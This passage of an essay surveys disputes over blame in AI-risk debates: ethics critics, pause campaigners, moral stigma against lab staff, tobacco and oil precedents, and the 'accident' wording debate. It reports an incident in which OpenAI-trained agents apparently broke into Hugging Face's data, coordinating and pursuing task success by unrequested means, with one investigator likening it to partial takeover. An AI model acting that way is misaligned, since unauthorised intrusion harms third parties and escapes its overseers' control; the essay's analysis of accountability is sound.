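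Khlaaf was just as critical of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the incident. One of its investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had written that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Khlaaf objected that METR had speculated about intent based on the agents' messages and written reasoning, without seeing the system logs. In some messages, the agents wrote about sacrifice for the collective. Khlaaf thought these resembled posts on hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, which may have been in the training data. She wanted investigators to find out what the data was and which behaviour OpenAI had rewarded.

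Khlaaf called OpenAI "the threat actor in this case", the security term for whoever is behind an attack, but she didn't accuse the company of wanting to hack Hugging Face. She said it had acted on purpose in the sense that it built agents with these abilities and gave them incentives to work together. That fits the causal claim. MIRI could describe the same events as misalignment, since developers had trained the agents to succeed at a task and the agents pursued success by means nobody had asked for. Khlaaf also uses some of the language that Bender and Inie distrust. She says the agents were "trying to achieve" their goal, and it would be difficult to explain the break-in without a similar phrase. But a sentence can have a machine as its subject without excusing anybody.

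Khlaaf and MIRI disagree about whether known precautions are enough. The AI Now Institute's *Jennifer Huddleston and Sarah Myers West on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* records Khlaaf's view that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody currently knows how to make a superintelligence safe, however careful the engineers are. The company is responsible for the precautions it left out if Khlaaf is right, and for building such a system at all if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

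### Companies that warn about their own products

Ethics critics are harshest about executives who say their own products could end the world. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem*, Bender called such talk "a large distraction and a sales technique", because it implies that the company has built something very special. Gebru made a similar case on 1 October 2026, two days after Donald Trump and several technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. According to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, even though existing laws could already hold them liable. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

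In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives. The tobacco executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk up future dangers, which makes documented ones look small and suggests that only the technology's makers can control it.

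Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from the European Union. A 2021 European Commission document didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement that Altman had signed in May, and seconds later she praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that a few months after that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The order of events fits his theory, but ordinary lobbying about costs could have had the same result. He thinks the executives probably just noticed that the story was powerful and kept telling it, and he doesn't claim to have found a plot.

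The marketing theory does not easily explain what the companies' own staff have said. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him insisting that this was not a marketing stunt and claiming that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the public warnings are understated. His former colleague Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Some of the industry's harshest opponents also find the theory insufficient. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, by Blix and Glimmer, calls it "dangerously inadequate" to dismiss what is happening as hype, and its examples of such dismissal include treating AI doomerism as advertising.

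An executive can sincerely believe a warning and also benefit from it. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) described both companies sharpening their warnings as they prepared to list on the stock market, and some critics thought investors were the intended audience. Outsiders cannot easily tell how calculated the warnings are.

Other criticisms apply whatever the executives believe. The AI Now Institute quotes Khlaaf's view that letting companies report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest, which exists even if the company is honest. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, attacked companies that warn of a "limited window" for society to protect itself while paying lobbyists to weaken the rules. It argued that a threat serious enough to require urgent government action also justifies binding rules on the companies creating it. This is a better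 argument than the charge that the warnings are marketing, because Public Citizen takes the warning at face value and asks the company to accept the consequences.

### Objecting to extinction talk, and objecting to missing decision-makers

Ethics critics often argue both that talk of human extinction is far-fetched and harmful in itself, and that stories about dangerous machines leave out the people who made the decisions. A person can hold either view without the other, and only the second bears directly on the no-villains framing.

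In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues object to extinction talk but say little about who is to blame. They argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, they say, and people could step in at every stage on the way to one. They compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and he could sign the paper comfortably because its argument would require very little of Google in particular.

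Khlaaf's position is closer to the reverse. She rejects the idea that AI systems have intent, but she told PBS that AI, like other technologies, could have a runaway and catastrophic effect "because we were negligent". She compared this to Chernobyl, where a nuclear reaction got out of control without the plant being intelligent. She added that she had never seen AI companies or safety organisations propose regulation as strict as the nuclear industry's. That is unfair to MIRI, if she meant to include it, because its leaders want governments to stop superintelligence altogether. AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously in a position paper, but complains that extreme hopes and extreme fears both fail to address responsibility.

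Coxon accepts the danger of extinction and also names companies. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, he told New York City councillors on 5 October 2026 that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also blamed a start-up habit of moving fast and fixing things later, which he thought might be acceptable for a photo-sharing app.

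Separating these objections matters more now than it did in 2023, because they have not held up equally well. Gebru and her co-authors called powerful digital minds "imaginary" and worried that the letter exaggerated what AI could do. Whether or not the agents that broke into Hugging Face have minds, a description of what they did would have sounded exaggerated when the statement appeared. The demand that builders answer for their systems doesn't depend on those systems being weak, and if anything, people have more reason to ask who approved a more capable system.

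### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics who object to extinction talk usually say that it distracts people. Lennard (2026) repeated the charge in September in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, naming data centres and AI weapons as the things people are asked to ignore. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the charge its most careful test in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They are mostly philosophers, and they rebuild the argument from press articles and blog posts as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract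 from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted the money and caused the alarm. In any case, more money could pay for work on both present and future harms.

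They agree that executives are prominent in policy debates and that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But tobacco and energy executives had the same influence while playing down the risks of their products, so wealth seems to explain that influence better than extinction talk does. Kayser-Bril uses the same comparison to show that AI companies are doing something new. Both points can be right, since money may give executives access to policy debates while talk of extinction affects what they ask for.

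The evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive publicly called his company's biased and inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" in 2024, which shows that present harms can force a company to respond. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's contracts stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks. They infer that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm, but this doesn't follow, because a company can talk freely about the distant future while stopping its staff from discussing current problems.

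Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These are good counterexamples to the claim that politicians now think only about the future, but they can't show how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

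Swoboda and colleagues dispute the premise that these effects would distract people, replying that attention isn't a fixed quantity. They cite Grunewald (2023), which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, and funding for organisations working on it held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. But they allow that extinction talk could cause some distraction, and that the two kinds of risk may call for different work. For example, removing bias from a dataset may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Overall, they find the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

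Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her co-authors attacked. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, but events in New York since then mostly support the paper. The New York State Senate (2026) reported on a hearing where the chair opened with a discrimination lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, and with chatbots said to have driven vulnerable users towards self-harm. She had chosen labour representatives for the first panel. At the city hearing where Coxon warned of extinction, councillors were considering bills that would give whistleblowers a share of fines and make companies disclose information about their AI tools. Gebru and her co-authors had also asked for disclosure. Legislators outside New York may behave differently.

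Richards and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument, because theirs is about particular rules. A government afraid of an uncontrollable AI might restrict the open release of models and datasets, which could make it harder for outsiders to inspect them and for small companies to compete with large ones. The two aims would then conflict even if the government could give both enough attention.

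### Naming the builder when nobody meant harm

Critics complain that the no-villains framing leaves out the decision-makers. Its defenders can answer by naming them, since nothing in the causal claim prevents this. In July 2026 Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Congress about the Hugging Face incident and called for legally enforceable standards on safety, containment and independent oversight. It pointed out that OpenAI had set the agents' objectives and controlled the safeguards, and it didn't need to accuse the company of wanting the attack.

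People who worry about extinction also name individual companies, even when the catastrophe they describe is accidental. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a round in which seven outside reviewers marked nine companies on 37 indicators, and the companies did worst on existential safety. The report on that round credited some of the companies' research but judged their measures inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system under human control.

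It isn't enough to say that humans are responsible, though. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or greed, so society should work on those and spend little on takeover scenarios. They reply that if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the claim is true but uninformative. To be useful, a critic has to identify which failing caused the harm, and that may require studying the same scenarios the critic wanted to set aside. The same applies to the slogan about builders. Khlaaf's account of Hugging Face is useful because she names particular decisions, such as running the agents without monitoring, that somebody could have made differently.

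Khlaaf also wants auditors to examine how companies work, not just how their models behave. She told PBS that audits should be compulsory, that the company shouldn't choose its auditor or what the auditor sees, and that the auditor shouldn't be friendly with the company or share its sources of funding. Her position directly challenges the friendly alliance between safety advocates and labs that Scott Alexander described in 2022.

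In the invented case of the failed power grid, one sentence can restore the builder to the account: "The model closed alarms for unrepaired faults after the chief executive had cut its safety testing." This includes both the technical failure and the decision, without portraying anyone as wanting people to die. Gebru would probably still ask where the training data came from and whether the utilities' workers had any say. But an advocate who follows the strategic advice to avoid naming culprits would have to leave out the chief executive, and then the ethics critics' complaint would be fair.

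## The pause campaigners' case for naming culprits

Pause campaigners accept that advanced AI could kill everyone, so they think it is a mistake to be polite to the people building it. Ethics critics mostly blame companies for harm that has already happened, but pause campaigners also blame them for the risk. They think someone who knowingly exposes everyone to a serious chance of death has already done wrong, even if the disaster never happens.

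Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026), an interview with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who supports her group, she put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 to 60 percent. Elmore was an effective altruist organiser for about a decade. She thinks her former colleagues go easy on the labs because so many of them work at one, would like to, or have friends who do.

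### A warning that condemns nobody

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the argument most bluntly in 2025, when he called for moral judgement on the people behind AI in his reply to Nate Soares. He included safety researchers at the labs, whose work he considers a kind of public relations.

Miller starts from the psychological claim that people morally judge other people, as well as actions and impersonal forces. Safety advocates often blame a force such as runaway competition, or a game in which each player's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. An advocate who blames only the incentives therefore leaves out who did it, which listeners would normally want to know.

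Miller also thinks that a warning without a culprit sounds insincere. Suppose an advocate tells a neighbour that AI companies are risking the lives of everyone's children, and the neighbour later learns that the advocate shares a house with someone who works at one of them. Miller thinks the neighbour will reasonably conclude that the advocate never meant it, because parents who believe somebody is threatening their children denounce that person and get others to help.

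Miller wants the ostracism to be temporary. He wants lab staff to feel intense shame for some months, after which advocates should offer them a way back. Staff could tell the public what they saw inside the companies and join the campaign against superintelligence. He argues that social primates have enforced cooperation this way for millions of years, so advocates needn't consider it unfair.

He had outlined the strategy two years earlier in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (Miller, 2023), which called for a non-violent movement and warned that violence for a cause is almost always counterproductive. That warning matters more now that someone has thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, as *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) recounts. One of Miller's precedents came from universities, where he said left-wing activists had stigmatised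 behaviour genetics and intelligence research so effectively that students stayed away, government funding dried up and leading journals rejected the work. He disapproved of those campaigns but proposed using the same methods against AI. It is an odd example, because if stigma works just as well against research Miller thinks is sound, its success isn't evidence that campaigners picked the right target.

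The point about sincerity is a good one, but advocates can show sincerity without condemning anyone. Elmore says that the first small demonstrations outside AI companies answered the obvious question of why nobody was in the street if the danger was so great. Marching shows that you mean it, and so does giving up a well-paid job. Elmore holds her allies to this standard too. When Shapira said that he owned shares in AI companies and often praised an AI coding tool on his show, she told him that it is morally corrupting to be invested in a bad future. Miller would need a further reason why advocates must prove their sincerity by denouncing other people.

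Miller's prediction that nobody will take a gentler warning seriously also looks too strong. According to Elmore, between 60 and 80 percent of Americans support her group's platform, depending on which part a pollster asks about. The public formed those views before most advocates had denounced anyone. People can tell a pollster they support a pause without doing anything about it, though, and Miller could fairly reply that he wants them to act.

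Stigma can also attract defenders to its target. When Miller made his case to conservatives, he listed ways AI could be used against them. One reader, who thought moral stigma was a potentially sensible strategy, objected that Miller had made AI sound like a liberal project, and that liberals with no opinion about AI might now support it because conservatives hated it.

### A philosopher joins Anthropic

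Elmore applies the argument to individuals. In April 2025, she wrote that anyone who joined a frontier lab hoping to influence it was deluded, and told such people to "Wake up and quit" (Elmore, 2025, *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*). Her best-known target is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. Seven months later, he announced that he was going to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. Elmore responded publicly with one word, "Sellout".

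Carlsmith's announcement contains most of the case against him. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He knew of no adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, at Anthropic or anywhere else, and he wrote that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone. He added that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of these companies to carry on.

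He went anyway, and he also explained why. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than one with it, mainly because he expected the company to do useful things that others wouldn't, such as sharing evidence of danger. He was less sure of this than he would have liked, but he didn't treat the question as decisive, because he thought a safety researcher could do good at a company that was bad for the world overall. He believed he was unusually well suited to this job. He also worried that a salary and shares would bias his judgement, so he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

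Elmore thought this candour made things worse. In her view, Carlsmith had listed every reason not to do something and then done it, as though making the list gave him permission. She was angry that people congratulated him for it. She told Shapira that hiring such a well-liked figure had probably reassured Anthropic's other employees that they were right to be there. She suspected he went because the work was exciting and he would face no punishment. His text neither confirms this nor rules it out.

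She has a better argument about the form of the excuse she calls the "Anthropic defense", which is that someone had to do a dangerous thing because otherwise a worse person would have done it. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so the person making the excuse can imagine whatever would justify the choice. This objection applies to Carlsmith's post, which says that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway. But a convenient claim about what would otherwise happen may still be true. Critics make such claims too, since saying that an employee should quit assumes something about who would take over the job.

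A commenter under *Selling out to AI companies is bad* took no position on whether people should work at labs, but offered an arithmetical argument about the worry that labs corrupt their staff. Every act of influence has a recipient, so across any group, people must receive as much influence as they exert. Yet the commenter suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. This doesn't show whether Carlsmith influences others more than they influence him. But if hundreds of people join labs expecting to change them from within, they can't all rely on being the exception, and the company usually has more to offer them than they have to offer it.

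Some people who doubted Carlsmith's decision did not want to call him names. A reader who commented on Elmore's *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”* thought he had probably made a mistake, and asked whether Elmore had explained the charge anywhere. It bothered this reader that Carlsmith hadn't answered a question about why he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. Asking why he didn't sign is a fairer test than guessing at his motives, because his stated beliefs seem to require him to sign.

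Shapira suggested another test of this kind. People whom the labs want to hire could insist on being free to say in public, "I work at Anthropic, but somebody should stop us." Carlsmith had already partly met this test on his own. Anthropic agreed that he needs its approval only for what he writes about his work there, and he wrote plainly in his announcement that companies like his new employer shouldn't be allowed to build superintelligence.

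Like Miller, Elmore allows that people can still change course. She asks lab staff to imagine that the world has recognised the danger and halted AI in time, and that the public now wants to know who took the risk. She thinks it would be just to jail people who knowingly imposed that risk, perhaps with leniency for those who cooperate. But she says she cares about punishment only as far as it helps prevent the disaster, and that she wrote the scenario for people who can still leave. Shapira didn't go as far as Elmore. He thought legislators should outlaw the work and punish anyone who breaks the law afterwards.

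There is a little evidence that her bluntness affects bystanders. Mordechai Rorvig, a journalist who interviewed her for Foom Magazine, had felt that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding, but her reply made him ask whether he had been too forgiving. He is only one person, but Miller has this kind of effect in mind, since a stigma depends on what everyone else will tolerate.

Elmore's wider attacks on effective altruists are harder to defend. Under a forum post called *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a donor to PauseAI complained of being grouped with people who work on AI development. Another comment quoted a survey of the Effective Altruism Forum's users in which only 5 percent wanted to speed AI up in a safe American lab. Another 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26 percent wanted some kind of pause now and 21 percent wanted one if a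 particular event or threshold called for it. If those figures are representative, most of the people she was criticising already agreed with some version of her main demand. Elmore could answer that their leaders and funders matter more than their opinions, and she does say that a core group sets the direction, but then she should criticise that group rather than effective altruists in general.

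### Recognising an opponent

Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI to brief politicians directly about extinction, thinks that concern for respectability holds back many safety advocates. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or what it would take to prevent it. In Alfour's view, most AI policy organisations act as if these people had heard the case and needed careful persuading, so the organisations worry a great deal about how they come across.

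Alfour's essay on enemies deals with a related kind of timidity. He uses "enemy" in a narrower sense than most people would. Two groups are enemies if their interests conflict in a lasting way, neither expects a settlement soon and both are active in politics. It is then reasonable to expect each to work against the other, even if neither is evil. Alfour calls Greenpeace an enemy of people who favour nuclear power, and cites a 2019 letter to Congress in which Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations called market-based and technological remedies "corporate schemes" and promised to oppose them vigorously. He thinks that nice people hesitate to call Greenpeace an enemy because they know it is full of nice people.

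Alfour's position is much less heated than Miller's. He compares politics to chess, which has a winner and a loser but also rules, and he thinks enemies can debate, negotiate and even form alliances. In his view, they are more willing to negotiate with someone who has some power. He and Andrew Critch therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Critch fears that calling a group an enemy will end the search for a deal, whereas Alfour thinks a group that never admits it has enemies will have nothing to bargain with.

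Parts of the AI industry now fit Alfour's definition. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Leading the Future, a network of political funding groups that launched with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The network promised to support candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who don't. An advocate can recognise this as opposition without judging Brockman's character.

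Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who started out in environmental policy, wants to count the whole AI industry among the culprits. He told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust an industry or let it control the story, after companies like Exxon "knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels". He complained that some safety advocates still sort AI companies into good guys and bad guys, although all the frontier companies are in the same dangerous race. This contradicts Scott Alexander's 2022 argument that shaming would do the most damage to the more conscientious labs and leave worse ones in front. De Simone's view is easier to accept if governments can stop every company at once, because then no worse lab could take the lead.

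De Simone also takes a warning from the climate movement, because climate change has become a partisan issue in the United States and he wants to avoid the same outcome for AI "at all costs". His group therefore tries to keep its message bipartisan, which limits how it can talk about culprits because many of them have well-known political allies.

### What tobacco and oil can teach

Campaigners often cite tobacco because researchers have measured the effects of a campaign that treated the industry as a villain. In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, set up with money from the states' legal settlement with tobacco companies, launched "truth", a national advertising campaign that told teenagers cigarette companies had deceived them. In one advertisement, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters.

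Farrelly and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*, used yearly surveys of about 50,000 American school pupils from 1997 to 2002 to check whether smoking fell faster in parts of the country that had seen far more of the advertisements. The share of pupils who smoked fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22 percent of that fall, or roughly 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. That is a large effect for advertising, but most of the decline had other causes, and comparing regions can't rule out other differences between them as well as a randomised experiment could.

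An earlier study, *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly and colleagues, 2002), comes closer to comparing a story with a culprit to one without. While "truth" was running, the tobacco company Philip Morris ran its own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke.", which blamed nobody. In telephone surveys, teenagers who had seen the "truth" advertisements held stronger views against tobacco, while those who had seen the company's advertisements tended to view the industry more favourably. But the two campaigns also differed in style, and Philip Morris had little reason to make its advertisements work.

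These studies support the idea that blaming an industry can change behaviour, but they measured the behaviour of potential customers. Miller's plan depends on employees feeling ashamed, quitting and talking, but the most famous tobacco whistleblower, Jeffrey Wigand, spoke out after his company had fired him. *Social Stigma and Executive Compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) found that chief executives of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies earn more than similar executives elsewhere, and explained the difference as payment for putting up with the stigma. If that is right, a disreputable industry may keep its staff by paying them more, which the leading AI companies can afford to do.

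Research on fossil-fuel divestment is less precise. Divestment campaigners ask universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in oil, gas and coal companies. In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) reviewed earlier campaigns, including those against tobacco and apartheid South Africa. They expected little direct financial damage, because universities and public pension funds had only a few percent of their money in these shares and other investors would buy what they sold. They thought the stigma would matter more, and noted that restrictive laws had followed almost every campaign they studied. But the same change in opinion may have led to both the campaigns and the laws.

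*Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (Schifeling and Hoffman) tracked the debate by using software to analyse about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. As the divestment campaign entered the news, milder proposals such as a carbon tax gained attention and respectability, although divestment itself made limited headway. This is encouraging for campaigners who would be satisfied with shifting the debate, but the study did not measure whether oil companies drilled less or found it harder to hire geologists.

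The comparison with AI is weakest on concealment. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major American tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that 63 to 83 percent of the projections by Exxon's own scientists had proved accurate, while the company publicly emphasised doubt. Campaigners could therefore tell teenagers and voters that companies had lied to them, which makes people angry even when they don't follow the science.

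The heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology could kill everyone, so campaigners can call them reckless but can't expose that risk as a secret. Campaigners may still have smaller things to expose. Elmore says that Anthropic had its staff sign the same kinds of secrecy and non-disparagement agreements that caused an outcry at OpenAI, and Carlsmith's announcement lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about the company. If documents confirmed Jacob Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, the comparison with tobacco would be much stronger.

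Campaigners against smoking also had time, and they could point to victims whom doctors had been counting for decades, whereas people warning about extinction have no victims to point to. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which faced an industry just as deeply rooted in the economy. But Transformer points out that the abolitionists founded their committee in 1787 and took twenty years to get the slave trade banned, and that full abolition took about three more decades. Many pause campaigners think they have far less time than that.

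### Condemning the work or the worker

The most useful objection to Geoffrey Miller came from a commenter who agreed with nearly everything else he said. The commenter accepted that the dispute is moral and political as well as technical, and was willing to describe research that makes AI more powerful as evil, but thought it was wrong to call people evil just because they are doing evil things. The commenter illustrated this with a story from the Talmud. Hooligans in Rabbi Meir's neighbourhood tormented him, and he prayed for them to die. His wife, Beruriah, told him that the verse he was relying on was a prayer for sins to cease, not sinners, and that he should pray for the hooligans to stop sinning.

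The commenter would tell a researcher that the work is evil, that the company's goal is among the most evil possible, or that anyone who ignores expert warnings will share the responsibility for killing everyone, but would not say "you are a bad person". People usually leave a job like this gradually, by doubting one part of it, making different friends and finding a new way to tell their life story. Calling them bad people makes each of those steps harder, and makes it harder for the two groups to negotiate. The commenter made exceptions, mainly for people who have thought about human extinction and would still welcome it.

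Another participant supported attaching moral stigma to lab jobs and had joined several protests, but worried about condemning someone wrongly. If you call someone evil, help drive them out of their community and turn out to be wrong, they argued, you can't just say "oops", and you may owe that person a great deal. They asked Miller for a practical guide to holding a firm moral line with friends who work at labs without immediately losing all of them. An alignment researcher at OpenAI in the thread doubted that stigma would work on people like him.

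Miller accepted that he was polarising people and said it was time to do so. He argued that lab researchers and safety advocates had spent a decade in respectful discussion and patient appeals for gradual change, and that well-meaning people had taken jobs at the companies to make them safer. "None of that has worked," he wrote, because AI was becoming more powerful faster than it was becoming safer. He wanted advocates to polarise the debate while they still had some influence.

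Miller also thought that money made the wrongdoing personal. Lab leaders pay people hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year, and he believed that most of those people know they are probably making extinction more likely. A commenter under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* made a similar point after someone offered to talk kindly with any researcher who works on making AI more powerful. The commenter cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But this counts against Miller's conclusion as much as for it. If the salary explains the behaviour, many other people would do the same for the same money, so the behaviour is better evidence about the job than about the character of whoever holds it. People who have talked themselves out of seeing a danger may be badly at fault, but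 they aren't knowingly doing evil.

The claim that a decade of cooperation failed has some support. *What just happened?* goes further, arguing that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more powerful and that their work helped three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety. Elmore adds that Evan Hubinger, who helped write Anthropic's first set of conditional safety commitments, once argued to her that such commitments were the best way to restrain a company. She says Anthropic has since abandoned two sets of them and he still works there.

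"None of that has worked" is still an exaggeration. Transformer credits the insiders' approach with President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. It also credits the approach with persuading labs to set aside substantial computing power for safety research. Donald Trump later cancelled the order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law. Nobody can say how much worse things would be if safety advocates had treated the labs as enemies from the start.

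Even if Miller is right that a decade of friendly persuasion failed, the commenter who told the story about Beruriah proposes something different, which is to tell lab staff to their faces that their work is evil. Advocates have hardly tried this, so the failure of friendly persuasion can't be evidence against it. Miller would have to show that calling people evil achieves something that calling their work evil doesn't, and neither his argument nor the studies of tobacco and oil come close to doing so.

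## Fault without malice: holding developers responsible for harm they did not intend

A driver who kills a pedestrian while reading a text message didn't want anybody to die, but the death is still the driver's fault. Some people reason about AI the same way. They accept the causal claim behind the no-villains framing, that a catastrophe can happen even if nobody wants it, but reject the moral claim that nobody would then be much to blame. They need to show that developers took less care than everyone else was entitled to expect, which means saying how much care that is and who owed it. Unlike Geoffrey Miller, they don't need to show that lab staff are bad people.

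### Whether "accident" excuses anybody

In a 2023 post, David Krueger objected to the common practice among safety researchers of sorting dangers into accidents and misuse. He expected companies to release AI carelessly and leave other people to bear the harm, and he thought neither word fitted that. He compared it to climate change, and thought it was the usual result with any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless governments regulate it. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, he argued, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are just somewhat selfish, he wrote, and will accept some risk of extinction in return for a large personal benefit.

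He thought the word "accident" lets off the people who research, build or release a system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also rejected in advance the excuses that nobody predicted the exact way the system failed and that everyone meant well. Rejecting the first excuse matters for AI because AI systems so often surprise their makers. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses can know it needs good seals without knowing which one will leak.

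Steven Byrnes replied that he had read this passage over and over and couldn't follow it, because people get blamed for accidents all the time. He gave the example of someone who drives for twenty seconds with his eyes closed, on a dare, and accidentally goes through the front door of an IKEA. Calling the crash an accident sounds natural and doesn't make the driver seem blameless. Byrnes wanted to use "accident" for every bad outcome that an AI's designers never wanted, however negligent they had been.

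Several people in the thread agreed with him. John Wentworth associated the word "accident" with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, which he thought was how industrial accidents usually happen. Another commenter pointed out that the aviation industry calls every crash an accident and still takes crashes very seriously. Byrnes later brought up Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. President Carter's commission had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame in its report.

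Other commenters supported Krueger. One said that road safety specialists were giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame, and compared "it was an accident" to a child's plea after breaking a vase. Another said that some car insurers write "collision" and decide separately who was at fault. Someone replied to the vase comparison that a parent would probably say "you should have been more careful", which accepts that it was an accident and still blames the child.

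Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", sounded more like an excuse than "accident" did, because it places the problem in the surroundings and leaves no particular person or company at fault. When a company has sold a product, he said, people who hear "accident" ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. His example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. People call the crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived regulators. Shah agreed that "accident" sounds blameless when nobody is releasing a product.

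Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that people who hear only about accidents will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. He also added to his post that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes agreed with that objection. He still found Krueger's reading of "accident" bizarre, but said he would try to add a few words of clarification in future.

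By the end, Krueger and Shah disagreed more about English usage than about AI. Their evidence was mostly anecdotes, which show that people hear the word both ways, so a speaker can't rely on either meaning. Shah's objection matters more in practice, because Krueger wanted more accountability and his preferred word may produce less of it. The solution is to mention both causes, for example by saying that competition rewarded companies for cutting their tests short and that this company cut its tests short.

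Another proposal in the thread was to replace "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". One commenter expected this to fail with the people it was aimed at, because a machine learning researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work may conclude that "recklessness risk" has nothing to do with him. The new wording would also turn a discussion about AI systems into one about developers' psychology. The commenter thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, more like breaking a plate than destroying the universe.

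Rob Bensinger had defined the distinction in terms of what developers intended. Krueger asked him whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. Elsewhere in the thread, Krueger wrote that a known side effect isn't an accident. Seb Farquhar thought Krueger was describing negligent but unintended harm, which the two usual categories left out and which might account for most of the danger.

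### Sorting risks by who is accountable

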